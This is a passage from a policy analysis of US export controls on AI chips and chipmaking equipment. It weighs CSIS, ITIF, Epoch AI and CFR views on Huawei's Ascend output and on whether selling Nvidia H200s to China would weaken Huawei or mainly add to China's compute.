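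In his Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen of CSIS (2025) accepts that American export controls increased China's desire for self-sufficiency, but separates this from its ability to achieve it. YMTC, a Chinese memory maker, put more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff to work on replacing American equipment in 2019, before any significant controls applied to it. China also came to dominate solar cells without American export controls. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, had ordered an EUV machine in 2018 and might have come close to the world's leading chipmakers if it had received it.

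According to an earlier CSIS report, Huawei's founder, Ren, said he was leading more than 2,000 Chinese companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028. This is good evidence of motivation, but it doesn't measure output. Another CSIS publication, *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, supports keeping the most advanced technology from China but argues that restrictions alone aren't enough.

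The two sides agree more about controls on chipmaking equipment than about controls on chips. ITIF wants to keep the controls on advanced equipment, which Allen considers the most important. Counting chips by foundry is more relevant to that policy than counting them by brand, because equipment controls restrict what SMIC can make but had no effect on the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC.

The critics may have a stronger case on software. Epoch AI thinks controls have constrained Huawei, but says they also push more work onto Ascends. Chinese developers then find faults in Huawei's software and help to fix them, which could make the chips more useful without any change in H100e. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR partly because it works better with Nvidia's CUDA software, according to RTHK's sources.

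### Whether selling Nvidia chips would weaken Huawei

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, defended H200 sales in an interview as a way to "take market share away from Huawei" with chips that were no longer the best (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Within days of the approval, he said China was rejecting the chips and was unsure whether the plan would work (Bloomberg Government, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025).

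Selling H200s would lower Huawei's market share almost automatically, because the total market would grow. It would reduce Huawei's output only if customers bought fewer Ascends. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that limited production capacity kept Huawei from meeting demand in 2026, and that it had raised the 950DT's price by 60%. More H200s might have held that price down and left Huawei with less money to invest. But while the shortage lasts, they would mostly add to China's compute.

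CFR warned that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Those H200s would provide 3 million H100e, 3.4 times as much as all of that year's Ascends. Counting by foundry strengthens the warning, because the H200s would provide 5.6 times as much compute as the Ascends with Chinese-made logic.

CFR predicted Beijing's response less well. It called China's refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and Patel and colleagues expected Beijing to relent once Huawei ran short of HBM. Yet about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026, even though Chinese companies wanted them and Huawei was still short of HBM. Sacks had judged Beijing's intentions better, but Beijing's resistance also meant the sales couldn't take much of the market from Huawei.
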